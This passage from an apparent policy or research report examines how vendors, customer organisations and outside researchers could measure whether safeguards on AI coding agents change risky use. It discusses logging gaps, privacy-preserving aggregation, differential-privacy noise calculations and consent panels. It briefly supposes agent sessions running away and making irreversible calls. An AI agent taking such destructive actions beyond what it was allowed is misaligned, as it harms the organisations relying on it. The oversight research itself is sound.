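The vendor, its customers and outside researchers each lack something they would need to measure an offset.

| | Vendor | Customer organisation | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Most users of its products | Its own staff | A sample drawn by the vendor |
| Same person over time | In its own products, but not reliably through the API | Yes | Not in Anthropic's pilot |
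| Text of requests and commands | Models and a few authorised staff can read it | If it turns on logging | No |
| Later harm or review | Seldom | Often, from incident and backup records | No |

Anthropic can link a person's requests in Claude Code, but it cannot reliably group separate API requests into sessions. It therefore cannot tell from API data whether ten irreversible calls came from one runaway session or ten ordinary ones, or whether anyone's behaviour changed after a safeguard was added. It also cannot see whether a customer's staff later reviewed the agent's work.

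Even when sessions can be linked to the same user, a random sample can leave out many of that user's sessions. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered about 235,000 people over seven months, an average of 1.7 sessions each. That is enough to describe how the population changed, but not to follow most individuals.

A customer organisation can follow its own staff and connect their sessions to outages. But Claude Code leaves commands out of its logs by default, and without them the customer cannot distinguish deleting a scratch file from deleting a database. Turning on prompt logging also turns on logging of Claude's responses by default, so a customer that wants only the prompts has to switch the responses off separately. The customer also has far fewer users than the vendor and cannot see other companies' data.

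### Workable compromises

A company can store a risk grade for each request instead of the text. A small model on the user's device could assign the grade, so the text would never leave the device for analysis. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that small models are less accurate and can slow the device down.

In a system that Google uses in production, the device encrypts the data and uploads it. A model then labels the data inside secure hardware that keeps Google from reading it, and only differentially private totals leave that hardware. Outsiders can verify which software handles the data, though the hardware may still leak some information through signs such as processing times.

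Adding noise to the totals preserves much more information than adding it on each device. If 10,000 users each added noise with a standard deviation of 71 to their own counts, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of 71 × √10,000 = 7,100 instead of 71. But Cheu and colleagues protect each upload separately, so someone who uploads often gets weaker protection overall.

For a trial, the company can decide before launch which totals to release for each group and period, such as the numbers of users, requests, risky requests and new permission grants. A few large totals rarely need suppression and weaken the privacy guarantee less than hundreds of small ones.

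Outsiders can't correctly estimate the uncertainty in the totals without knowing how much users vary. If 10,000 users take 80,000 irreversible actions, an outsider who treats the actions as independent would calculate a standard error of √80,000 = 283. If the standard deviation between users is 15, the correct figure is 1,500. Outsiders can calculate this if the company also releases the sum of the squared user counts, here about 2.9 million. With a cap of 50 actions per user and ε = 1 for this statistic, the added noise has a standard deviation of 50² × √2 = 3,536, or about 0.1% of the sum. If the trial assigned whole teams, the company should release the sum of the squared team totals instead.

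To answer some questions, a company has to follow individual users and read their requests, which it can do with a panel of users who consent. Panel members may respond differently from other users, as may the consenting accounts in Anthropic's flagged-session sample. Suppose 40% of users join, and a safeguard raises the risky share of tasks by 0.2 percentage points among them and 0.6 points among everyone else. The average increase across all users is 0.44 points, but even a perfectly run trial within the panel would find 0.2. The company should ask for consent before anyone learns which trial group they are in, then use the totals for all users to check whether the panel's response is typical.

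Outside researchers can also design an analysis for the company to run. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, three research groups wrote questions for Clio and received only aggregated results. Anthropic could review their findings for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that could help people break its usage rules, but otherwise had no say in the conclusions. METR's sample contained about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from before and after a model release, and a similar sample could include conversations from before and after a safeguard's launch. But METR's sample included only consumer accounts that had opted in, and no Team, Enterprise or API customers.

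Nobody could read the conversations, so mistakes from badly worded questions were hard to catch. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data. For a safeguard study, staged agent sessions of known risk would be a better test. The pilot was also slow and took a lot of staff time. Clio can record facts computed without a model, such as the number of messages. Anthropic could therefore add each session's trial group and let outside researchers compare requested risk between the groups.
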